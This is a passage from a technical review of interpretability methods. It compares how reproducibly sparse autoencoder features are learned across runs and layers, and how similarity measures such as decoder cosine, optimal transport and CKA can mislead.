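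Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature with 96 autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's was at least 0.7. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. This figure is not directly comparable with 42 per cent, because the matching used only decoder directions, the model was different and the dictionaries were narrower.

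Unstable features, which recurred in at most 5 per cent of runs, had little effect individually. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, which recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and next-word prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But some unmatched features have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose found one that fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted well when it would fire.

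The decoder directions of the unstable features filled a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable features, and largely the same part in each run's dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often find the same region but divide it along different axes. Matching features one by one would miss that agreement, just as it would for two rotated codes.

Published dictionaries also need to be checked for a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so these dictionaries may match each other better than independently initialised ones would.

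### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. If retraining replaces the features, explanations of the old ones cannot carry over, and nobody can easily check a mechanism built from them. Their score is the average cosine under the best one-to-one assignment:

consistency = (1/m) × max over assignments of Σ |cos(d_i, d′_match(i))|

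Here m is the number of features in each dictionary and d′_match(i) is the decoder direction assigned to feature i. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is the score of a well-tuned dictionary rather than a typical score.

A score of 0.80 is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, because an average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular. At a threshold of 0.9, the shared fraction would be zero in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. In Song and colleagues' data, 83 per cent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their score also leaves out the encoder and counts opposite directions as a match. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would score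 about 0.15 by chance.

To test whether cosine similarity tracks meaning, Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched features were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. This is good evidence that pairs with very high cosines are closer in meaning than pairs with very low ones. It doesn't justify a threshold of 0.7, because pairs just below and just above 0.7 were in the same group, and each average came from only 20 pairs.

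Consistency also depends on how common a feature is. The rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most common. An average over all features can therefore hide poor reproducibility among the rare ones.

A low score between two dictionaries doesn't necessarily mean that either has missed a feature. In an artificial test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 features each. The true features had close matches in each dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. The extra features gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same concept.

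The two studies disagree about which design is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation strength than in TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary had many rarely active features, which lowered its average. They also cite a theorem that guarantees identical dictionaries under exact sparsity, perfect reconstruction and enough varied data. But with 16,384 features and only three active at a time, the guarantee would require more than 10²⁴ examples, so it has little bearing on real training runs.

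The effect of the measure is easiest to see when the dictionaries stay the same. Suvorikova and colleagues computed several scores for five dictionaries of 64 features, trained on a tiny language model whose activations have 64 dimensions. These are the averages on stories about animals:

| Measure | Mean, one-to-one | Mean, nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
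| Decoder cosine | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1% |
| Cosine of firing strengths | 0.57 | 0.63 | 31% |

Switching from one-to-one to nearest-neighbour matching changes the averages slightly, but switching the measure changes the shared fraction from 1 to 31 per cent. Both measures have baselines above zero here. Random directions in 64 dimensions would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.3, and the baseline for firing cosines is high because a quarter of the features are active on each token.

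None of these scores measures whether matched features have the same effect on the model. Li recommends reporting both the number of pairs that pass an ablation test and the number that have a high decoder cosine similarity.

### A penalty on the weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make features more reproducible by penalising the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. In TopK dictionaries for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the fraction of features strictly shared across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. These percentages cover only features they call alive, whose encoder vector and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1.

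The gain is much smaller in the number of shared features than in the percentage. With 40 active features per token, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. If 35 per cent of those were shared, that would be about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from using a smaller dictionary. They did not train an ordinary dictionary of about 1,700 features for comparison, which would settle the question.

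Their experiment on images of handwritten digits shows more clearly that similarity measures can mislead. All the dictionaries had 1,568 features and decoder directions of length 1, and their encoders started as copies of the decoders.

| Score across three seeds | No penalty | Squared-weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour decoder cosine | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour decoder cosine above 0.7 | 48% | 43% |
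| Strictly shared, all features | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Strictly shared, live features | 1.7% | 22.5% |

The penalty made the dictionaries less reproducible when measured by decoder cosine, but much more reproducible when measured by the strict test. Someone who reported only one of these scores could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

The penalty also seemed to improve steering. Among features with a valid explanation, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. But only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary had a valid explanation, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one, so part of the increase could come from excluding features that were hard to explain.

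### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

If one dictionary has more features than the other, a one-to-one match leaves some unmatched. Leask and colleagues instead match groups of features. They link a feature of the smaller dictionary to a feature of the larger one whenever the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set of features as one group. They count features of the larger dictionary with no link as novel.

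They then turn the smaller dictionary into the larger one, a process they call stitching. First they add the novel features one at a time. Then, for each connected group, they replace the smaller dictionary's features with the larger one's. In GPT-2, they repeated this process four times to go from 768 features to 12,288. Adding novel features increased the number active on each token and, on average, reduced the reconstruction error. Swapping groups reduced the error further and usually lowered the number of active features. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some information, and the larger ones also described shared information with fewer active features.

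Some groups contained several features from each dictionary, so the larger dictionary had done more than split the smaller one's features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a small dictionary that has three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine features for combinations such as "blue square" and "red circle". Each input then needs one active feature rather than two, but no feature in either dictionary has a one-to-one counterpart in the other.

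The threshold strongly affects cases like these. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. At the threshold of 0.7 used for GPT-2, the combined direction is linked to both, and such links connect all 15 features into one group. At 0.75, all nine combinations would count as novel, although the smaller dictionary already had every colour and shape.

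A combination of three equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each part, so it would count as novel even with a threshold of 0.7. Such combinations may well exist. When Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions, it split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But combinations of known parts can't account for most of the novel features, because adding such combinations would usually have raised the error instead of lowering it.

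### Similar behaviour without the same features

Reconstruction can appear to stop improving with more training data long before the features stop changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. Scores on several other tests, such as finding a known concept with a single feature, were also often close or did not improve steadily with more data.

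The strict test gave a different picture. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Design | Activations used | Encoder and decoder pick the same counterpart | Also at least 0.7 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active features per token over a batch instead of the number on each token. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on a counterpart for two thirds of its features, but almost none of those features were close to their counterparts. In one poorly aligned pair from the ReLU dictionaries, a feature for the word "average" in statistical text was matched with one for mathematical formatting. Agreement between the two assignments shows only that no other assignment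 is better overall, so it is weak evidence of a match without a similarity threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually match one trained on all the data if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best set of features. The experiments on different seeds give little reason to expect that condition to hold.

The percentages are hard to interpret. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would almost never happen with independent starting weights, so the runs probably began from the same weights, which makes matching easier. Judging how low 29 per cent is would also require knowing how well two full-data runs with different seeds match. The finding that more data keeps improving the match after reconstruction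 has levelled off does not depend on that comparison.

### Energy-weighted transport

Suvorikova and colleagues let each feature spread its match over several counterparts. They use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of weight onto another at the lowest cost. Soft matching does this with equal weights for all the features in a dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each feature by its energy, the mean of its squared firing strength:

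w_j = mean of h_j²

Dividing by the dictionary's total gives weights a_j for one dictionary and b_k for the other, each adding up to 1. The cost of moving weight from feature j to feature k is

c_jk = 2(1 − co-activation of j and k)

The cost is 0 for features that fire in constant proportion and 2 for features that never fire together. The plan P_jk says how much weight goes from j to k. Each row must add up to a_j and each column to b_k. Among the plans that satisfy this, they choose the one that minimises

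Σ P_jk c_jk + ε × (divergence of P from the plan a_j b_k)

The plan a_j b_k spreads each feature's weight over the whole other dictionary, regardless of similarity. A larger ε keeps P closer to this plan, which makes the matches more diffuse. The total Σ P_jk c_jk measures how different the dictionaries are, and each feature's contribution to it shows where they differ. P_jk / a_j is the share of feature j's weight that goes to feature k.

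The earlier absorption example shows what the plan adds. Give P's "starts with S" feature an energy of 10, of which 2 comes from the word "short", and its "short" feature an energy of 2. In Q, the general feature has an energy of 8 and the merged one 4. As ε approaches 0, the plan approaches this table, shown before dividing by the total of 12:

| | "Starts with S" in Q | Merged feature in Q | Total |
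|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" in P | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| "Short" in P | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The general feature sends 20 per cent of its weight to the merged feature, the same share that the merged feature absorbed. One-to-one matching did not show this.

A split is simpler. If a feature divides into two parts with 70 and 30 per cent of its energy, the plan sends 70 per cent of the feature's weight to the first part and 30 per cent to the second. When the comparison includes only these features, the column totals allow no other plan, so the choice of similarity measure doesn't affect the result. In a full dictionary, weight can also move to or from other features, so the shares may not measure splitting or absorption.

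Suvorikova and colleagues give an example from two of their 64-feature dictionaries, each of which has a feature whose strongest words include "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75 per cent of the first feature's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight. The first feature has only about 55 per cent as much energy as the second, so it could not have supplied more. The second feature is also less specific, with 54 per cent of its energy on family words compared with 81 per cent for the first. A nearest-neighbour match would pair the two features without showing that the first covers only about half of the second.

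### What changes the transport plan

The 64-feature dictionaries matched slightly less well on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors from zero with energy weights, but only 1.5 with equal weights.

Small changes in the total can hide larger changes in the matches. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 features, the change in energies between the two topics and the change in costs pushed the total in opposite directions and almost cancelled out. Yet Suvorikova and colleagues found that 70 of the 120 transport shares they tested differed significantly between topics. So a match found on one kind of text may not hold on another, even when the two dictionaries look equally similar overall on both.

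Energy weighting also gives a few very active features a lot of influence. In the larger models, between 2 and 16 of a dictionary's 3,072 or 6,144 features supplied half of its energy. These features fired in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. They matched well, so they accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent of the total matching cost. The features that supplied the last 10 per cent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. Most of a dictionary's features are in that low-energy group, and the total alone would not show how badly they match.

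The choice of ε can affect the result more than the topic does. When a dictionary is compared with itself, all of each feature's weight should return to that feature. In the 64-feature dictionaries, 99.8 per cent of the weight did so at ε = 0.10, but only 69 per cent at 0.30 and 21 per cent at 0.60. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries, less than 30 per cent did so even at 0.10. A feature in those dictionaries could appear to have many counterparts only because the transport plan was too diffuse, so a self-comparison is needed before treating the shares as evidence of splitting.

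Making ε very small also has a drawback. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if estimation errors change the costs by at most δ, the entries of the plan change by at most 2δ/ε in total. Halving ε doubles this limit, so a sharper plan may need more text to be reliable.

Rare documents also cause error, because a few of them can supply much of a feature's energy. In a simulation where 1 document in 200 was of an influential type, 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents contained none of that type. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for samples of 1,024 documents. Resampling the same documents can't fix this, because it can't add a type of document that the sample lacks.

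### Transport within a pair of features

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport to compute the similarity of a single pair. They take the K tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and represent the feature by the model's activation vectors at those tokens. Each vector has a weight proportional to the feature's firing strength there. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one weighted set of vectors onto the other:

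distance(i, j) = min over π of Σ π_pq cost(z_p, z_q)

Here z_p and z_q are activation vectors from the two features' sets, and π_pq is the weight moved between them. After computing these distances, Cao and colleagues match each feature to its nearest neighbour. Several features can therefore share a counterpart, and the weights of the two dictionaries don't have to balance, whereas in Suvorikova and colleagues' plan they do.

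This distance can be small for features that never fire together. The invented features for dollar amounts in news reports and in contracts have a co-activation of 0, but the activations where they fire could be close. The distance can also make different features look identical, because the formula doesn't include decoder directions. If two features fire most strongly on the same tokens in the same proportions, the distance is 0 even if their decoder directions are perpendicular.

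Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds the true match when the nearest candidate is closer than the next by more than twice the estimation error. They define the true match as the candidate with the smallest distance in unlimited data, so the proof shows that a limited sample can give the same answer as unlimited data. It does not show that the matched features mean the same thing. Cao and colleagues designed the method mainly for features in different layers, where the decoder directions belong to different activation spaces. To compare those features, they take the tokens on which each one fires and look up the activations for those tokens at the same layer.

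## Relating features in different layers

Features in different layers can be related by persistence or by production. In persistence, the model carries a concept forward, so both layers' dictionaries have a feature for it. In production, one feature helps cause another, which may represent a new concept. Suppose layer 7 has a feature for dollar amounts. If layer 8 has one too, the residual stream may have carried the concept forward. If layer 8 instead has a feature for contract prices, its MLP block may have combined the dollar amount with the legal wording around it. A measure of persistence should give the dollar-amount and contract-price features a low score, even though one helps produce the other.

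### Why directions can carry over

Comparing decoder directions across layers makes sense because the residual stream is a running sum. If a feature contributes h_i d_i to the stream after layer 7, that vector is still part of the sum after layer 8 unless layer 8 writes something that cancels it. A dictionary for layer 8 can then learn the same direction. This reasoning doesn't apply to activations outside the stream's coordinates. For example, Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries describe activations with 2,048 dimensions, while the same model's residual stream has 2,304, so the cosine between their decoder directions is undefined.

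A direction can stay in the residual stream even if the same feature doesn't keep firing in later layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one, whereas the researchers had expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on. In Pythia models, the variance in the layer at which a feature fired was only about 1 to 10 per cent as large within a single token as across all tokens.

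A feature may stop firing in later layers because activations get longer from layer to layer, so a contribution of fixed length makes up a shrinking share of the total. Lawson and colleagues rescaled the activations and let only the 32 strongest features fire, so a concept could drop out of the top 32 while its direction was still in the residual stream. Later layers may also represent the same concept along a different direction. To test this, they applied the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations towards the coordinates of the last layer. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. This suggests that the main explanation is not a change of coordinates that the tuned lens can correct.

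### Tracing a concept by its direction

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace features backwards. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the nearest decoder direction in the stream before that layer, in the output of its MLP block and in the output of its attention block. Which cosines are high suggests where the feature came from:

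| Close match in the previous residual stream | Close match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried forward |
| yes | yes | carried forward and altered |
| no | yes | newly created |
| no | no | not explained by cosine |

What counts as a close match differs from layer to layer. To trace a feature across more layers, researchers link the nearest matches in neighbouring layers into a chain. Small differences can add up along the chain. If two links each have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine between the two ends can be as low as 0.28, and with a third such link it can be negative.

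Laptev and colleagues tested how often the proposed links in Gemma 2 2B are real by removing a feature's predecessor and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the nearest match worked much more often than removing one picked at random from the five nearest, so the ranking contains causal information. For a predecessor in the previous residual stream, some success is almost automatic, because a direction removed at one layer will usually be missing at the next. The test left out features with no active predecessor among the matches, so it did not measure how many real links the method misses.

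Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, use one-to-one assignment instead. Their dictionaries give each feature a threshold θ that its encoder's result must exceed before it fires. They multiply the decoder direction by θ and divide the encoder weights by θ, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged, then look for the assignment with the smallest squared difference between matched weights. For the decoder part, the squared lengths add up to the same total under every assignment, so this is equivalent to maximising

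Σ θ_i θ_j cos(i, j)

over the matched pairs. Features with high thresholds therefore count for more and tend to match each other. A language model that compared descriptions of the matched features rated this version better than matching without the thresholds. In a comparison between layers 19 and 20, decoder directions alone worked about as well as all the weights together, while encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

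When features in layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B were matched to features in other layers, their descriptions became less alike with distance but stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Before layer 10, hardly any matched features had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries are the cause, because their average number of active features changes sharply between early layers, falling from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3. Choosing dictionaries with more similar averages across layers gave matches that predicted the next layer's activations better.

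They also skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict its output. From about layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to next-word prediction. But in late enough layers, reconstructing the previous layer's activation without any matching worked about as well. The test is therefore better evidence that neighbouring activations are similar than that the matches are correct.

### Tracing a concept by when its features fire

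Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, set decoder cosine aside after unpromising early results. They were concerned that the stream's organisation might change between layers, and that a comparison of weights ignores the data. Instead, they ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and compared when features in neighbouring layers fired. Besides Pearson correlation and Jaccard, they used two measures that depend on which feature comes first. If i is the earlier feature and j the later one, then

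sufficiency = n_11 / n_i

necessity = n_11 / n_j

Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings in which the later one also fires, and necessity is the share of the later feature's firings in which the earlier one also fires. A feature counted as firing only if it reached 20 per cent of its own maximum strength.

Some features persisted almost unchanged. A feature for the word "panic" had a close counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers. Balcells and colleagues used a correlation of 0.95 as the threshold for persistence, which they chose by judging whether pairs of explanations meant the same thing. But at that threshold, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 per cent did in later layers.

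A missing counterpart could mean that the next dictionary failed to learn a concept that was still present. To check, they looked for the lost features' directions in the next dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. This makes omission less likely, but it doesn't show that the concepts had left the residual stream. If the next dictionary had split a feature or merged it with others, it could still reconstruct the feature's direction, leaving no trace of it in the error.

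Necessity and sufficiency can also suggest how features combine. Two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for names linked to Estonia, both fired almost every time a layer-2 feature for Estonia did. Balcells and colleagues liken this to a logical AND, but high necessity means only that the later feature rarely fires without both earlier ones. In a true AND, it would also fire whenever both of them do. Similarly, high sufficiency from two earlier features resembles an OR, but in a true OR the later feature would also never fire without at least one of them.

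Ablating an earlier feature changed a later one more, on average, when the pair scored higher on any of the four measures, though this relationship was weakest for Jaccard. Co-activation across layers is therefore some evidence that the earlier feature helps produce the later one, but does not prove it.

These studies give conflicting results about where in a model features persist. Balcells and colleagues found fewer close counterparts in later layers. Laptev and colleagues found that later layers mostly carry existing features forward, and Balagansky and colleagues found their best matches in later layers. The studies used different models, dictionaries and measures, so it isn't clear whether the conflict comes from the models or the methods.

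Crosscoders relate features across layers without a separate matching step. Barez and colleagues describe how the encoder combines activations from several layers by addition to give each feature a single strength, while a separate decoder for each layer gives the feature its direction there. The same feature can therefore have different directions in different layers. Lawson and colleagues point out that, because each feature has only one strength for all layers, a crosscoder cannot show it becoming stronger or weaker from layer to layer.

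### From what one feature writes to what another reads

For production, the natural comparison is between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder vector. If feature i fires at strength h_i, and its contribution reaches feature j's layer unchanged, it adds

h_i (d_i · w_j)

to the encoder's result for feature j, where w_j is j's encoder vector. The dot product d_i · w_j is called a virtual weight. It can be large even if the two decoder directions are at right angles, as when a feature reads "dollar amount" and writes "contract price". A persisting feature can also have a large virtual weight with its successor, because the successor has to read the direction that the earlier feature wrote. A large virtual weight together with a low decoder cosine is therefore a better sign that something new has been produced.

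In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute virtual weights between the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so its virtual weight to a later feature uses the sum of its decoder vectors for the layers before that feature's layer. The main difficulty is interference. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight that never affects the model. For example, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

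Their remedy is to weight each connection by co-activation:

weighted strength = V_ij × (mean of h_i h_j) / (mean of h_j)

Here V_ij is the virtual weight, and the fraction is the average strength of the earlier feature, weighted by how strongly the later feature fires on each token. Suppose one earlier feature has a virtual weight of 3 and an average strength of 0.01, while another has a virtual weight of 0.05 and an average strength of 40. Their weighted strengths are 0.03 and 2, so the second feature now ranks above the first. For the game-name feature, the reordered list contained many more connections that made sense.

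Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the weighting. It turns some tiny virtual weights into very strong connections, as in the second invented connection, so it does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly. If an earlier feature completely suppresses a later one, the two never fire together, so the weighted strength is 0 despite the large effect. The formula also covers only the direct path through the residual stream, so it omits effects that attention carries between tokens and effects that pass through other features.

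Ameisen and colleagues trace influence on individual prompts by building a graph of all the active features and adding up one feature's influence on another along every path. The rank correlation between this influence and the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature was 0.72. This result supports tracing from decoders to encoders on a given prompt, but it does not validate the co-activation-weighted strengths, which they judged by how interpretable the connections looked.

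Cross-layer features can hide how features interact across layers. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. The resulting graph was simpler, but it no longer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through the layers.

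Researchers can also train dictionaries so that features in neighbouring layers correspond more clearly. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. In GPT-2 small, a feature's five largest virtual weights made up 50 per cent of its total absolute weight, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary autoencoders. The figure was 19 per cent when all layers shared one encoder, so that a feature with a given number read the same direction in every layer. Kaneko and colleagues note that these weights measure potential coupling, not exact causal contributions, and that their training method favours a high score on this measure. Their ablation and steering tests measure effects on the model's output, so they don't show whether the linked features in the next layer respond.

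### Testing triples of features

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tests production more directly. It uses dictionaries for the residual stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the MLP output of layer 8, and the residual stream after layer 8. Each candidate is a triple made up of a feature s in the earlier stream, an update feature u that the MLP writes, and a feature t in the later stream. For example, if s is the dollar-amount feature, the MLP might write a contract-price feature u, which then appears in the later stream as t.

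The researchers ran the model on 20 million tokens and gave each triple an interaction score:

interaction = (mean of h_t given s and u − mean of h_t given s − mean of h_t given u + mean of h_t) / standard deviation of h_t

"Given s" means averaging only over tokens where s fires. Suppose t has an average strength of 0.1 overall, 0.5 when s fires and 1 when u fires, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two increases added up, t would average 1.4 when both fire, and the score would be 0. If t averages 6 instead, the score is 9.2, but even a score this high doesn't show that s and u cause t to fire.

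They therefore took tokens where s and u both fire, removed u's contribution from the MLP output, and ran the later dictionary's encoder on the altered stream:

ablation effect = (mean of h_t before − mean of h_t after) / standard deviation of h_t

An effect counted as strong if it was at least 2 in either direction. Of 262,735 triples tested, 38,125 passed, or 14.5 per cent.

Decoder cosine can be judged here by its precision, the share of triples it selects that have strong effects, and its recall, the share of strong triples it selects. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

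| Selection rule | Precision | Recall among tested triples |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of u and t at least 0.7 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Cosine of u and t at least 0.5 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Either u or s has a cosine of at least 0.7 with t | not reported | 12.0% |
| Either u or s has a cosine of at least 0.4 with t | not reported | 37.9% |
| Every tested triple | 14.5% | 100% |

A tested triple with a high cosine between the update feature and the later feature is almost five times as likely to show an effect as one picked at random, so a high cosine is good evidence of an effect. But a low cosine is poor evidence that there is no effect, because both cosines were below 0.7 in 88.0 per cent of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 62.1 per cent.

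### How selection and the definition of "strong" affect the result

The recall figures apply only to the triples tested. The researchers kept the most active features on each token, then favoured triples in which s and u fired strongly and the MLP block as a whole changed t a lot. Further filters reduced about 199 million candidates to 262,735. If the stream carries a feature forward and the MLP doesn't change it, the triple ranks last. The experiment therefore tests how well cosine finds production, and its low recall is little evidence of how well cosine finds persistence.

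The definition of a strong effect matters just as much. The standard deviation appears to cover all tokens, including those where t is inactive. If t fires on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, its standard deviation is only about 3 per cent of that strength, so a 6 per cent drop on the tested tokens counts as strong. If t fires on one token in ten, the drop has to be 60 per cent. A stricter definition, such as requiring t to switch off, might select different triples and change cosine's recall.

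Low-cosine triples can also pass because decoder cosine measures neither of the quantities that determine the effect of removing u. The encoder reads the stream immediately after the MLP, so removing u changes the encoder's result for t by u's firing strength times the virtual weight between them. Virtual weights multiplied by typical firing strengths would be a fairer test of whether weights can predict these effects, but the study compares only decoder cosines.

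The researchers interpret most strong triples as interactions that depend on the earlier feature. The main ablation cannot establish this, because it removes only u and only on tokens where s is already active. Establishing it would require a comparison with tokens where u fires without s. In a smaller test, the researchers ablated s, measured u, and found a strong effect in 91.9 per cent of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This is good evidence that earlier features help activate the update features in those pairs, but it is equally consistent with a chain from s to u to t and with a joint effect of s and u on t.

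In Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22, decoder cosine did better. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 per cent of the 12,139 strong triples, and both were below 0.4 in 18.9 per cent. But the researchers ablated only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples, so they don't know how many of the rest were strong or what cosines those had. The full list could give a higher or lower figure, and the Gemma result isn't directly comparable with Pythia's 88.0 per cent. Applying the same cut to the Pythia triples would remove one difference between the two results.

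The Gemma test also included a ranking by cosine. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between u and t included 68.2 per cent of the known strong ones, while the top 30,000 by the cosine between s and t included 13.8 per cent. Picking 30,000 of the 231,198 triples at random would find about 13 per cent. In that model, the update feature's direction was a useful guide to what it would produce, but the earlier feature's direction was almost no help.

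## Scoring whole sets of features, and how such scores fail

Matching features one by one produces thousands of separate scores. RSA, CKA and Procrustes instead compare two whole systems and give a single number. Neuroscientists and deep learning researchers have found several ways these scores fail, most of which would also affect a comparison of two dictionaries.

### A few strong directions can decide the score

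CKA adds up squared dot products between units, so a direction with ten times the variance of another has a hundred times the weight. Suppose a network's activations vary along 100 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 100 along one of them and 1 along each of the others. Deleting the 99 weak directions removes half of the total variance, but the CKA between the original activations and what remains is 0.995. Procrustes is much more sensitive to the deletion because it weights each direction in proportion to its variance. When both activation tables are scaled to length 1, their dot product after the best rotation is 0.71.

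A task may depend on low-variance directions. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which CKA did not detect the deletion of these directions, even when deleting them significantly reduced a classifier's accuracy on the activations.

RSA with Euclidean distances has a similar weakness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks that each learned two tasks. A good score would be highest for pairs of networks that learned the same two tasks, lower for pairs with one task in common and lowest for pairs with none. RSA can mislead here when one task's feature accounts for much more variance than the other's.

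Two systems may also share variation that has nothing to do with the task. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), the RSA score soon levels off because irrelevant shared variation outweighs the relevant part. The paper's alternative score compares two systems only along the directions that carry information about the task.

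### A few inputs can decide it too

One input that lies far from the rest can outweigh thousands of others. Take n centred activation vectors, copy them, and move a single vector x in the copy. As the distance grows, a theorem by Davari and colleagues implies that the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

CKA → 1/(n − 1) × ‖x‖² / (mean squared length of all the vectors) × √D

D is the effective number of dimensions the original activations fill. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and equals the number of units if they spread evenly in all directions. With 10,000 inputs, an x of typical length and a D of 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though 9,999 of the vectors have not moved. The limit is this low because nearly all the variation in the copy is now the difference between one input and the rest, which accounts for very little of the variation in the original.

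If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, that layer computes exactly what it did before, and the network's output doesn't change. Davari and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using 10,000 training images. They moved one class further from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to be moved much further.

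Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA scores chosen in advance. Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers and display the results as a map. Starting from a network with 85.9 per cent accuracy, Davari and colleagues penalised it for departing from a target map and for changing its outputs. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4 per cent after they made them look different. They also produced maps that resembled a carrot and a Christmas tree. In the network whose layers all looked alike, some images of one class had moved away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest, although the training had not specified how to reach the target.

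These manipulations show what can happen, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter them. But the problem has occurred naturally in at least one case. Several studies found that the later layers of very large networks looked almost identical under CKA, and Nguyen and colleagues later traced this to a few dominant inputs.

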